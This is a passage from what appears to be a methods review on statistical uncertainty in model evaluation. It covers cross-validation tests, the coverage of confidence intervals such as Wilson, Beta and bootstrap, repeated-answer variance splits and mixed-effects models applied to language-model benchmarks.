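Bethard's point about families is a valid limit on what a seeds-only comparison can establish. But when researchers draw every setting at random, the average depends on the ranges they chose and includes settings that nobody would use. People who adopt a method normally tune it first, so repeating the search seems closer to measuring what they need to know. A seeds-only comparison is still valid for the claim in the first row of the table, and a paper that makes only that claim needs nothing more.

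Eve and colleagues also count tuning, including the choice of checkpoint, as part of the method, provided that it uses only the training data.

### Repeated splits and the ordinary t-test

New training data is often the hardest thing to supply. A researcher with plenty of data can set aside one test set and divide the rest into several separate training sets, which gives independent runs. If there are only a few hundred examples, the researcher has to use the same data for both training and testing.

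One approach is to split the data at random, train both methods on one part, test them on the other, and repeat with new splits. Another is *K-fold cross-validation*, which divides the data into K equal parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. Both approaches give one difference in test performance per split. The ordinary t-test divides the average of these differences by s/√J, where s is their standard deviation and J is the number of splits.

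That formula requires independent gaps, and these are related. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets have eight of the ten parts in common. Random splits also reuse test items. If ρ is the correlation between the gaps from two splits, and σ² is the variance of a single gap, then

Var(average gap) = σ²(1 − ρ)/J + ρσ².

The t-test estimates only the first term. The second comes from having drawn this particular data set, and it stays the same however many times the data are split. If the number of splits, J, is large enough, a difference due to chance can therefore be statistically significant.

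Dietterich found this in simulations of two equally good methods. With random splits, the t-test's false-alarm rate was far above the 5% target and rose with the number of splits. Dietterich then tried two real algorithms, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, on samples of 300 examples from three problems, handicapping the more accurate one on each problem until they matched. The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation had a false-alarm rate of up to twice the target. Dietterich concluded that nobody should use the t-test with random splits.

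McNemar's test stayed within the target throughout, even though it uses only one training run. The test sets contained about 100 items, so item noise was probably large enough to hide the training noise. That result would not carry over to a test set with thousands of items, where item noise is smaller relative to training noise.

### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich traced the false alarms from cross-validation mainly to the average gap, which was occasionally very far off, and only slightly to an underestimated variance. The *5×2 cross-validation test* therefore does without the average:

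1. Divide the data at random into two halves. Train both methods on each half and test them on the other, which gives two gaps.
2. Compute the variance of the two gaps, which is half the square of their difference.
3. Repeat with four new divisions, for five variances in all.
4. Divide the first gap of the first division by the square root of the average variance.

The result approximately follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, so it is significant at the 5% level if it is above 2.57 or below −2.57. Each method needs ten training runs. Because each division splits the data in half, its two training sets share no examples, but the test compares methods trained on only half the available data.

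Dietterich acknowledges that several assumptions behind the t distribution are false here. The five divisions reuse the same data, and within each division the training half for one gap is the test half for the other. Dietterich chose five divisions because using fewer or more raised the false-alarm rate in exploratory trials, perhaps because few divisions give a noisy variance and many give variances that are too closely related.

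In the experiments with real algorithms, the test's false-positive rate stayed within its target, and the test detected slightly more real differences than McNemar's. Dietterich recommends it when a researcher can train each method ten times, and McNemar's test when only one run is possible. Neither has much power on small data sets. In the letter-recognition problem, the tests detected a true difference of ten percentage points only about a third of the time.

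The 5×2 test uses only one of the ten gaps in its numerator, so changing the order of the divisions can change the result. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result could depend on factors that should not matter, and proposed a version that combines all ten gaps. In simulations, the combined version had fewer false alarms and more power.

### The Nadeau-Bengio correction

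In 1999, Nadeau and Bengio instead tried to add the missing term to the t-test. The term's size depends on ρ, which they approximated by the share of the data held out for testing, because two random test sets have that share of their items in common. This overlap would be the only reason for the gaps to be correlated if all the splits led to the same trained models.

With that value of ρ, the squared standard error becomes

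s² × (1/J + n_test/n_train),

where the ordinary t-test has s²/J. The extra term makes a large difference when there are many splits:

| Procedure | Corrected standard error, as a multiple of the ordinary one |
|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 1.5 |
| 30 random splits, a third of the data held out | 4.0 |
| 100 random splits, a third of the data held out | 7.1 |

The correction requires no extra training, but it depends on an approximation that may be wrong for a particular algorithm. In practice, different splits produce different models, and how much the models differ depends on the training method. Another proposal, which *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* attributes to Remco Bouckaert, keeps the ordinary statistic but replaces the theoretical degrees of freedom with values found by experiment.

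### Why no exact formula exists

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no method of estimating the correlation from the cross-validation itself can work for every distribution of data, although such an estimate would be better. For estimators built from squares and products of the errors, this can be shown with a little algebra.

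Let each of the n items have an error with mean μ and variance σ². Two items in the same fold have errors with covariance ω, because one trained model handles both. Two items in different folds have errors with covariance γ, because each item helps to train the other's model. With m items per fold, the variance of the cross-validation average is

σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n.

An analyst can estimate the expression from squares of errors, which average σ² + μ², and products of two errors, which average ω + μ² or γ + μ². The expression's three weights, 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, add up to 1, so combining the squares and products with those weights gives the right variance plus μ². Cancelling μ² requires weights that add up to zero, and those give the wrong variance.

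Ordinary standard errors don't have this problem because the covariances between independent items are known to be zero, which leaves only σ² to estimate. After cross-validation, the analyst would have to either assume something about the covariances or use a second, independent data set.

The theorem shows that no estimator is right on average in all situations. Some approximations, such as the Nadeau-Bengio correction, still work well in many of them.

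### Cross-validation still reduces variance

Cross-validation lowers the variance even though the variance is difficult to estimate. Eve and colleagues measured the reduction as a *sample gain*, the number of times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. With a gain of five, repeated splitting with 200 test items is as precise as one split with 1,000.

Under the Nadeau-Bengio approximation, the gain should level off quickly and never exceed 5 when 20% of the data is held out. In simulations with 200 splits, the gain was 4.8 for ridge regression, a stable linear method; 10 for a small neural network; and 15 for a method that draws new random features for every fit. On real data from tissue scans and online reviews, gains reached about 11 after only 20 splits.

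The differences between algorithms come from how similar the errors of separately trained models are. Eve and colleagues derive the approximation

gain ≈ K/(1 + (K − 1)ω),

in which K is the number of splits and ω is now the share of data held out times the correlation between two models' errors on the same items. If the models always make the same errors, the correlation is 1 and the gain levels off at five for a 20% test share. With a correlation of one third, it levels off at 15. Unstable methods therefore have the most to gain from further splits. A researcher can estimate ω after three to five splits and stop early if it is high.

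These gains apply only to evaluation noise. Eve and colleagues measured each model's error against its accuracy on a much larger set of items, which removes differences in true accuracy between runs. Using more splits also averages out these differences, but the published gains don't include that benefit.

The better precision also does little for significance tests. In the experiments on real data, 20 splits ranked two methods correctly more reliably than one split did, at least where the true difference was clear. Tests computed within a single cross-validation detected the same differences far less often, and adding splits did not help. This is to be expected, because with 20% of the data held out, the corrected standard error never falls below half the standard deviation of the gaps, however many splits the researcher adds.

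Repeated splitting can also change which method appears better. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews. BERT had slightly higher average accuracy, but XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of single splits. XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn, which lowered its average. Averaging over 20 splits put BERT first in 56% of repetitions, compared with 24% for a single split. A developer who can retrain after a failure might still prefer XLM-RoBERTa, since the average includes failed runs that the developer would discard.

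## Simulation studies of whether intervals keep their promise

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. Researchers can't check this on a real benchmark because they don't know the true value, so they run simulations in which they set the true value and count how often the intervals contain it. These studies agree that on short tests the normal interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time, while the Wilson interval comes close to 95%. The test length below which the normal interval falls short depends on the true values the researchers chose and on the type of score.

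### Counting how often an interval is right

A coverage study has four steps:

1. Choose a true value, such as an accuracy of 95%.
2. Draw a test set at random from a population with that value.
3. Compute an interval from the test set.
4. Repeat thousands of times and record the share of intervals that contain the true value.

That share has its own sampling error. With 10,000 repetitions and a coverage of 95%, the margin is about 0.4 points.

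For right-or-wrong scores on independent items, the binomial distribution gives the answer exactly. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 95% takes a test of 20 items:

| Correct answers | Probability | Normal contains 95% | Wilson contains 95% | Clopper-Pearson contains 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% | no | yes | yes |
| 19 | 37.7% | yes | yes | yes |
| 18 | 18.9% | yes | yes | yes |
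| 17 | 6.0% | yes | no | yes |
| 16 | 1.3% | yes | no | no |
| 15 or fewer | 0.3% | no | no | no |
| Coverage | | 63.9% | 92.5% | 98.4% |

The normal interval does badly because a perfect score gives it zero width, and this model gets a perfect score more than a third of the time. The problem nearly disappears on a longer test with more mistakes. If A's true accuracy is 84%, the normal interval from a 500-item test contains that value about 94.5% of the time.

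### Why coverage jumps

Most users expect coverage to rise steadily towards 95% as a test gets longer. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the normal interval's coverage jumps up and down instead:

| True rate | Coverage on a shorter test | Coverage on a longer test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.6% with 30 items | 92.8% with 98 items |
| 50% | 95.1% with 17 items | 90.4% with 18 items |
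| 0.5% | 94.5% with 591 items | 79.2% with 592 items |

The jumps occur because the number of right or wrong answers in a test must be a whole number. For example, suppose the 0.5% in the last row is a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. If the model gives exactly one harmful answer during the test, the interval's upper limit is just above 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592. The extra trial therefore makes the interval miss the true rate whenever there is exactly one harmful answer, which happens about 15% of the time.

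Tiny differences in the true rate have similar effects. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2% for a model that fails 10.6% of the time and 91.1% for one that fails 10.7% of the time. Coverage drops because the interval after six failures ends at 10.65%, so it includes the first rate but not the second.

Textbooks often allow the normal interval if a test should produce at least five right and five wrong answers on average, or at least ten of each. Brown and colleagues calculated that its coverage can still fall to 87% under the first rule and 90.5% under the second, however long the test. The corresponding minimums for Wilson's interval are 93.6% and 93.8%. Its coverage also jumps, as it must for any method that doesn't randomise its limits, but the jumps are smaller. Its coverage dips to about 84% when a test produces 0.18 failures on average.

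Wilson intervals achieve this better coverage while being about as wide as normal ones, averaged over all true rates. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" for anyone who doesn't need its guarantee. For 40 items or fewer, they recommend Wilson or the Jeffreys interval, which is a Beta interval with a slightly different prior. For longer tests, they suggest a simpler method, which adds about two right and two wrong answers to the data and then applies the normal formula.

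### Eighty thousand simulated evaluations

Bowyer and colleagues ran the largest such test aimed at language models. In each experiment they drew 100 true values at random and simulated 200 test sets for each value at each of four lengths: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. That makes 80,000 simulated evaluations. They covered five settings:

| Setting | Off target on short tests | Close to target |
|---|---|---|
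| One model, independent items | Normal, bootstrap; Clopper-Pearson is too wide | Wilson, Beta |
| One model, related items | Normal, clustered normal, bootstrap, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian model of the clusters |
| Two models, different items | Normal | Bayesian |
| Two models, same items | Paired normal, bootstrap | Bayesian |
| F1 | Delta method, bootstrap | Bayesian |

For one model on 100 independent items, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Some of the shortfall comes from scores of 0% and 100%, which give an interval of zero width. The true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so all 101 possible scores were equally likely, and the two extreme scores account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses. They matter much more on shorter tests. For the same spread of accuracies, an exact calculation gives an average coverage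 of 77% with ten items and 50% with three, where the model gets every item right or every item wrong on half of all test sets.

The bootstrap has the same weakness. Bowyer and colleagues used the percentile version with 10,000 resamples, so the poor result cannot be due to too few resamples.

In the setting with related items, each cluster's success rate varied around the model's overall rate. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals had coverage below the target because they ignore the clusters. Miller's clustered formula also had coverage below the target, because a test of at most 100 items contains few clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters kept its coverage near the target at every test length.

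For two models tested on different items, Bowyer and colleagues also tried replacing 1.96 with the larger factor from the t distribution. Coverage improved, but on the shortest tests the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful. They also examined the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success by the other's. An interval based on Fisher's exact test guarantees coverage for this ratio, but it was infinitely wide in 43.5% of cases with three items and still in 1.9% with 100 items.

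### Truths that suit the Bayesian intervals

The Bayesian methods had an advantage in these simulations because the true values in all five settings came from the same distribution that the Bayesian intervals used as their prior. For one model on independent items, this guarantees the result. If true rates follow the prior, the Beta interval contains the true rate 95% of the time whatever the score, so its average coverage is exactly 95% at any test length, and the simulation could only have revealed a programming error.

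Wilson's interval uses no prior, so its good coverage is stronger evidence. The normal interval and the bootstrap do have poor coverage, but how poor depends on how many of the simulated models had very high or very low accuracy.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested the Bayesian intervals with a wrong prior, keeping the uniform prior but drawing the true accuracies from narrower distributions centred on 50%, 83% or 17%. In the 83% case, most models were between about 77% and 90% accurate, a plausible range for a group of competing models. The Bayesian intervals for a single model became too wide, but the excess shrank quickly as items were added. An overly wide interval is less informative than it could be, but this is a safer error than being too narrow. The Bayesian intervals' coverage generally did not fall below the normal interval's, and on short tests it was often still better.

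They also fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%, simulated 3,000 test sets for each, and got much the same results. In paired comparisons, the Bayesian and paired normal intervals had very similar coverage when the two models were equally accurate, but the Bayesian interval was more reliable when one model was much better.

The single-model checks include true accuracies only up to 95%, and the Beta interval has a serious fault above that. A model with a true accuracy of 99.9% gets a perfect score on a 20-item test 98% of the time. The middle 95% of the Beta distribution then ends at 99.88%, just below the true accuracy. After any lower score the interval ends lower still, so its coverage for this model is zero, while the Wilson interval's coverage is 98%. Brown and colleagues avoid the fault by extending their own Bayesian interval to 100% after a perfect score. Using the most probable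 95% of the distribution instead of the middle 95% has the same effect. An analyst who uses Beta intervals for safety tests or nearly solved benchmarks needs one of these changes.

Items in the same simulated cluster were also unusually highly correlated, at about 0.6 on average. Miller's published standard errors imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. Ignoring clusters would therefore do less damage on tests like MGSM and RACE-H than the simulation suggests, at least if their clusters are the same size as the simulated ones.

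Better non-Bayesian methods for comparing two models also exist. Bowyer and colleagues mention one, Robert Newcombe's hybrid score interval, but don't use it because it is harder to implement and missing from standard software. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull describe a simpler method in a comment printed with the paper by Brown and colleagues. Adding four invented results, one success and one failure for each model, greatly improves the normal interval for the difference between two models tested on separate items. The simulations show that the plain normal interval is poor for comparisons with few items, but not that a Bayesian interval is the only alternative.

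### Populations built from real results

André and colleagues took their true values from real models instead of a prior. They collected results on 24 medical-imaging tasks. In half of them, the model outlines an organ, tumour or other structure in a scan, and in the rest it sorts images into classes, such as types of skin lesion. They had 19 trained models for each group of tasks, giving 456 combinations of a model and a task.

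For each combination, they smoothed the real results into a continuous distribution and treated it as the whole population. Its average, or whichever score they were studying, was the known true value. They then drew 10,000 test sets at each of several sizes, mostly from 10 to 250 cases, and computed the intervals. They chose this design because the real scores rarely followed a standard curve and were often lopsided, with many good results and a few very bad ones, which a simulation based on a normal curve would have missed.

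With only ten cases, the choice of method mattered:

| Score | Method | Typical coverage with 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the correct outline | t interval | 92.5% |
| Average overlap with the correct outline | Bootstrap, three versions | 88% to 89% |
| Accuracy | Wilson | close to 95% |
| Accuracy | Percentile bootstrap | 91% |
| Accuracy | BCa bootstrap | 88% |

These differences shrank as the number of cases grew. For average overlap, BCa matched the t interval from about 50 cases, and the percentile version was close behind. For accuracy, Wilson's advantage was meaningful only below about 25 cases. Even with the right method, a ten-case test was uninformative, because the typical interval was about 50 points wide for classification and 20 for outlining.

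The bootstrap looks much better here than in the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues. With ten items and evenly spread true accuracies, 2 of the 11 equally likely scores give a bootstrap interval of zero width, so its average coverage cannot exceed 82%. André and colleagues found a median coverage of 91% over models and tasks. Few of their models were close to 0 or 100% accurate, and a minority of very bad cases hardly affects a median. The medical figure is probably the better guide for a developer whose model scores around 80%. Neither figure is much help for a test that the model nearly always passes, because coverage there depends heavily on the exact pass rate.

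Among the bootstrap versions, the percentile version was the most dependable, and the basic version usually had the worst coverage. BCa was often the best for averages of lopsided scores, but it failed badly for medians, where its coverage got worse as the number of cases grew. Leaving out one case at a time produces at most three different medians, too few to estimate BCa's acceleration reliably. This matters because BCa is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library.

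A population built from real results lacks any rare failures that the original test set missed, and some of the test sets were small, one with only 53 images. The worst coverage for average overlap occurred where the data contained a few extreme failures, so a population without them can make an interval look more reliable than it is. André and colleagues repeated the study with three other ways of smoothing the data and reached the same conclusions, but smoothing cannot supply failures that nobody observed. They also assumed independent cases and did not consider data with several images from one patient.

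### Lopsided scores and rare classes

The number of cases needed varied far more with the type of score than with the interval method. These are typical figures for the percentile bootstrap:

| Score | Cases for 92.5% coverage | Cases for an interval 5 points wide |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap with the correct outline | about 25 | about 250 |
| Balanced accuracy | about 50 | about 1,000 |
| AUC | about 25 | more than 1,000 |
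| Average distance from the correct outline | about 75 | not comparable |

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A confidence interval for AUC can have nearly the right coverage and still be too wide to be useful.

Outlining needs fewer cases than classification for good coverage because each image yields a fractional score based on thousands of pixels, while a classified image is either right or wrong. Distances need more cases because they have no upper limit, so one badly misplaced outline can be many times worse than a typical one. A small sample often contains no such case, which makes the interval too narrow and centres it on too good a value. In a statistical model fitted by André and colleagues, the skewness of the scores explained 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage approached 95%.

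Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on each class, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. Intervals needed roughly 50 cases to reach about 94% coverage for ordinary accuracy, and three times as many for balanced accuracy. André and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary accuracy pooling all the classes, which gives a larger effective sample because each image contributes one entry per class. But an image's entries all come from a single prediction, so they cannot add much information.

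Small classes seem a better explanation. One of the skin-lesion datasets has 127 test images in five classes, two of which contain only six images each. A sample of 50 images would include two or three from each of these. If the model gets all the sampled images in one of them right, the bootstrap samples will show no variation in that class's accuracy, even though it makes up a fifth of the balanced score. The study's failures fit this explanation, since 18 of the 23 combinations with unusually poor coverage for balanced accuracy at 50 cases had unevenly sized classes. A developer planning such a test should therefore count the items in the rarest class, because a large total doesn't help if that class is tiny.

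### What separates Miller from Bowyer

Miller recommends the normal interval for language-model tests with "a large number of questions". Bowyer and colleagues also accept it on tests with thousands of questions, but tell researchers not to use it with fewer than a few hundred. They don't name an exact threshold, because it would depend on the context. They would use Wilson or Beta intervals on tests of any length, since these do as well as the normal interval on long tests.

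The number of mistakes, or of correct answers if those are rarer, is a better guide to whether the normal interval is adequate than the number of items. One of Miller's examples uses HumanEval, which has 164 problems. A model that solves 137 of them has a normal interval of 77.9% to 89.2% and a Wilson interval of 77.1% to 88.4%, a difference that would rarely change a decision. On a test of 1,000 items, the minimum Miller suggests for new tests, a model with a true accuracy of 99.5% is a harder case. The normal interval covers the true accuracy only about 87% of the time, and Wilson's about 96%, because the model makes only five mistakes on average, compared with 27 in the HumanEval example.

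The two positions are harder to compare for other types of score. Miller's formula applies to partial credit, unlike Wilson's interval. For averages of bounded scores on a few dozen cases, the medical results support the formula with the t factor in place of 1.96. Miller allows the bootstrap for F1 and other scores that are not averages, but Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too narrow on tests of up to 100 items. Their Bayesian alternative is safer at that length, even allowing for the favourable prior in their simulations.

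The main unresolved case is tests whose items fall into clusters of related items. Both sides agree that ignoring the clusters is a mistake. Miller demonstrated the clustered formula on tests with 250 to 1,045 clusters, where it should work well. Bowyer and colleagues showed it failing on tests of at most 100 items, with very similar items in each cluster. Many real tests lie in between, such as EU-Agent-Bench, which has 60 clusters, one for each original request. With that many clusters, the formula probably gives an interval that is slightly too narrow, but neither paper measures by how much. An analyst could find out by simulating test sets with the same number of clusters and a similar correlation within them, then counting how often the interval contains the true value.

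## Question-level results from language models

Evaluators who record the result of every answer to every item can measure how much of a score's variance comes from item noise and how much from answer noise. In the measurements published so far, repeated answers narrow the interval around one model's score only modestly, but they often help much more when comparing two models.

### What item-by-item records reveal

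Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave AI agents ten attempts at each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. An agent here is a model combined with a program that lets it read files and run commands. From the records, they estimated how often an agent would solve a problem in all, some or none of five attempts:

| Agent | Average score | Solved all five times | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
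|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |

DeepSWE-preview solves more than half of the problems at least once in five attempts, but it reliably solves less than about a sixth of them. A reader who sees only the 34.4% might assume that it can solve about a third of the problems and not the rest.

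Item-by-item records also give a much better estimate of answer noise than total scores do. Wang considers 100 questions that a model answers five times each, with a 50% chance of being right each time. An estimate based on the variance of the five total scores is typically off by about 70%, because it uses only five numbers. Computing the variance of the five answers to each question, then averaging over the 100 questions, reduces the typical error to about 3%.

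### How much repeated answers can help

Two answers per item are enough to split the variance. Suppose model A answers its 500 items twice. It is right both times on 400, wrong both times on 60, and right once on 40, so its score is still 84%. If A's chance of success on an item is x, two answers differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is twice the variance of a single answer. The answer part of the variance is therefore half the share of items with differing answers:

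½ × 40/500 = 0.04.

The total per-item variance is 0.134, of which 0.094 comes from differences between items. Averaging the two answers lowers A's standard error from 1.64 points to 1.51, and averaging unlimited answers per item would lower it to 1.37.

With K answers per item, the answer part is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1), where p̂ is the share of right answers on an item. The item part is the variance of p̂ between items, minus 1/K of the answer part. The subtraction removes the answer noise that remains in p̂. When Wang omitted this step in comparisons on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five answers per question, the estimate was about 70% off, and adding more questions did not help.

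Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty has much more answer noise. The item part is 1/12 and the answer part 1/6, so with K answers per item the variance is

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / n.

| Answers per item | Variance, compared with one answer | Standard error, compared with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 6 | 44% | 67% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 58% |

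Having the model answer each item twice cuts the variance by a third, and more repeats can cut it by at most two thirds in total. Doubling the number of items would halve the variance, because each new item also adds a new answer.

Repeating questions can help less on real tests than in Miller's example. Zhou and colleagues measured the ratio of the variance with one answer per question to the variance with unlimited answers, which equals 1 plus the answer part divided by the item part. This ratio is 3 in Miller's example. On their 99 programming problems, it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71 across models, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. Most models either always or never solved a given problem, which leaves little variation for repetition to average out. The temperature was also fairly low,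 at 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues leave open whether repetition would help more at higher temperatures.

Repeats can still be a good use of money when new items are expensive. If a new problem costs c_p and a single answer costs c_g, the best number of answers per problem is

√((answer part / item part) × c_p / c_g).

With Zhou and colleagues' typical variances, five answers per problem are worthwhile when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as an answer. They see a better reason to collect repeated answers, which is to estimate the two parts of the variance. An analyst needs that estimate to compute an interval for performance on the fixed list of problems, and two or three answers per problem are enough to get it.

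### Why a lower temperature is no cure

Miller's true-or-false example showed that setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise can turn it into item noise, which repeating the questions can't reduce. Wang observed such a shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. In comparisons between models, answer noise was larger than item noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while their total stayed about the same.

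Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make an agent do the same thing on every run. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models, each with two agent programs, at the developers' recommended temperature and at zero. Using zero did not reduce the variation between runs in any of the six pairings. The software that runs a model splits the arithmetic differently depending on the hardware and on what else it is processing, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change which word the model picks. In one case, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run, and to look through the source code more generally in the other. The first run ended with an edit in the wrong place, and the second solved the problem.

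Changing the temperature can also change the score itself. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to get a steadier score may therefore measure a considerably weaker system than the one people use.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats temperature as a choice that evaluators should report, along with how much the results change at other temperatures. It treats prompt wording as another source of random variation, which evaluators can reduce by averaging over several wordings. This is reasonable only if all the wordings specify the same task and answer format. Otherwise, the average mixes scores from different tests.

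### Wang's all-pairs measurements

Pairing cancels much of the item noise in a comparison, but the remaining error depends on which two models are compared. Wang studied how much it varies in practice, using millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. For every pair of models on a test, Wang computes the paired standard error described earlier and, where there are several answers per question, splits it into item noise and answer noise. Wang leaves pairs more than five standard errors apart out of the main plots because it is already clear which model is better.

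The paired standard error turned out to be predictable. For two models of similar accuracy, it is usually close to the standard error of one model's score:

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy of either model. For A and B, the rule gives 1.64 points, and the actual figure was 1.48. A reader who has only the published scores can therefore make a rough paired comparison. On a test of 500 items with scores around 84%, a gap of about 3.2 points would be significant.

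Wang explains the rule with a statistical model. Each item has a chance of success, u, that is the same for both models, and u varies between items according to a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p. This distribution puts most values of u near 0 or 1, as in the real data. Half of each model's variance then comes from differences between items and half from randomness in the answers. Subtracting the two scores cancels the item variance, because both models have the same chance on each item, but the variances from their answers add. The difference therefore has variance p(1 − p), the same as a single model's score.

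Item difficulty varies somewhat between real models, so some item noise remains in paired comparisons, but it was usually smaller than the answer noise. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per item, the item part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the answer part. Averaging several answers per item is therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating a single model's score, where the full item noise remains.

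On HumanEval, averaging alone or pairing alone lowers the gap needed for significance from about 11 points to 8, because each reduces only one kind of noise. Using both lowers it to between two and four points. Wang notes that many comparisons in Meta's Llama 3 report show gaps smaller than an unpaired test requires, which is the only requirement readers can check from the report's confidence intervals.

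Averaging several answers per question helps less when models answer consistently but differ in which questions they can solve. Zhou and colleagues paired the models' results by problem and collected five answers to each, but still could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard at the 95% level. They had only 99 problems, and the low sampling temperature already kept answer noise small.

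Wang also reports exceptions to this pattern. When models score near chance on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, most of their right answers are lucky guesses, so pairing removes little of the variance and the rule underestimates the error. One coding system on the SWE-bench leaderboard was an outlier because it used a deterministic filter to select its answers.

All of Wang's data come from tests that score answers as right or wrong, so the rule may not hold for partial credit or for ratings of writing quality. The analysis also omits Miller's correction for clustered questions, so the rule could give a standard error that is much too small on a test such as DROP, which has many questions about each passage.

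Average accuracy can also be the wrong basis for a comparison. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has a much higher average. But if users can check solutions automatically, as with formal proofs, they can run A until it succeeds and eventually solve every problem, while B would still solve only half.

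### What the spread between runs leaves out

Evaluators often run a model several times on the same test and report the spread of the scores. That spread reflects variation in the model's answers (answer noise) but not in the choice of problems (item noise), because every run uses the same problems. Devstral-2's ten scores with nano-agent had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.8 points around the average. That interval is valid for the 500 problems in the test, but the interval for all problems of the same kind should be about ±3.7 points if the problems are independent.

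Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on answer noise alone. Bjarnason and colleagues' advice on sample size has the same limitation. They calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a two-point improvement with 80% power, given a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This calculation applies to the fixed list of problems. To detect a two-point improvement on similar problems in general, the total standard error must be at most 2/2.80, or 0.71 points. If item noise alone contributed one point to the standard error of the paired comparison, no number of runs would be enough.

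Training curves, which plot a model's test score as training proceeds, have the same weakness. Wang imagines two models, A and B, that can answer only the test questions in their training data. Each model's data contains about half of the test's questions, chosen at random, and B's happens to contain a few more than A's. B would lead on every rerun and throughout training, although it is no better than A on new questions.

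Training curves are a better guide when answer noise dominates. Wang compared two training runs, A and B, that started from the same checkpoint, and evaluated them on SWE-bench Verified at intervals. B's curve was above A's throughout. In an unpaired bootstrap over the 500 problems, A came out ahead in many resamples, so that method gave little evidence that B was better. Pairing the results by problem gave z = 1.7, just short of significance. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised z to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005).

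That increase is close to what the variance split predicts. In these runs, the item part of the paired standard error was about a sixth of the answer part, so averaging five results should roughly halve the total error. The higher z-score is strong evidence that one trained model is better than the other. It doesn't show whether B's training method would produce the better model again, because each method still has only one training run. Wang's separate check on training seeds is relevant to that question.

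### Mixed-effects models and the NIST report

Averages and variances treat each model separately. A *mixed-effects model* fits all the results at once, and Keller and colleagues recommend a version for right-or-wrong scores, the generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form,

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item,

where P is the chance of a right answer. The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of success, which can take any value, while P always stays between 0 and 1. Each AI model has its own fixed ability. The item difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution, so the fitted distribution also describes items that are not in the test.

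Keller and colleagues applied this approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual exam. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the resulting intervals for GPQA-Diamond:

| Method | Benchmark accuracy (these items) | Generalized accuracy (items of this kind) |
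|---|---|---|
| Simple average, treating items as random draws | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average of repeated answers, with a formula suited to the target | Valid and much narrower | Valid and somewhat narrower |
| Mixed-effects model | Not shown | Narrowest |

The methods gave nearly the same accuracy estimates, but the conclusion could depend on which questions the comparison was meant to cover. Some pairs of models differed significantly when it covered only the benchmark's own questions, but not when it covered similar questions in general.

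The mixed-effects intervals are narrower because the method assumes more about the data. If item difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, or if different items are hard for some language models, the intervals may be too narrow. NIST claims the advantage only when the statistical model is well specified, and notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data.

The fitted difficulties for GPQA-Diamond show that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. The variance split can also distinguish tests with the same average score. A set of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent on each table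 question, but their success varied more from question to question. Collecting repeated answers would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the score more on the logic task, while adding questions would reduce it more on the table task.

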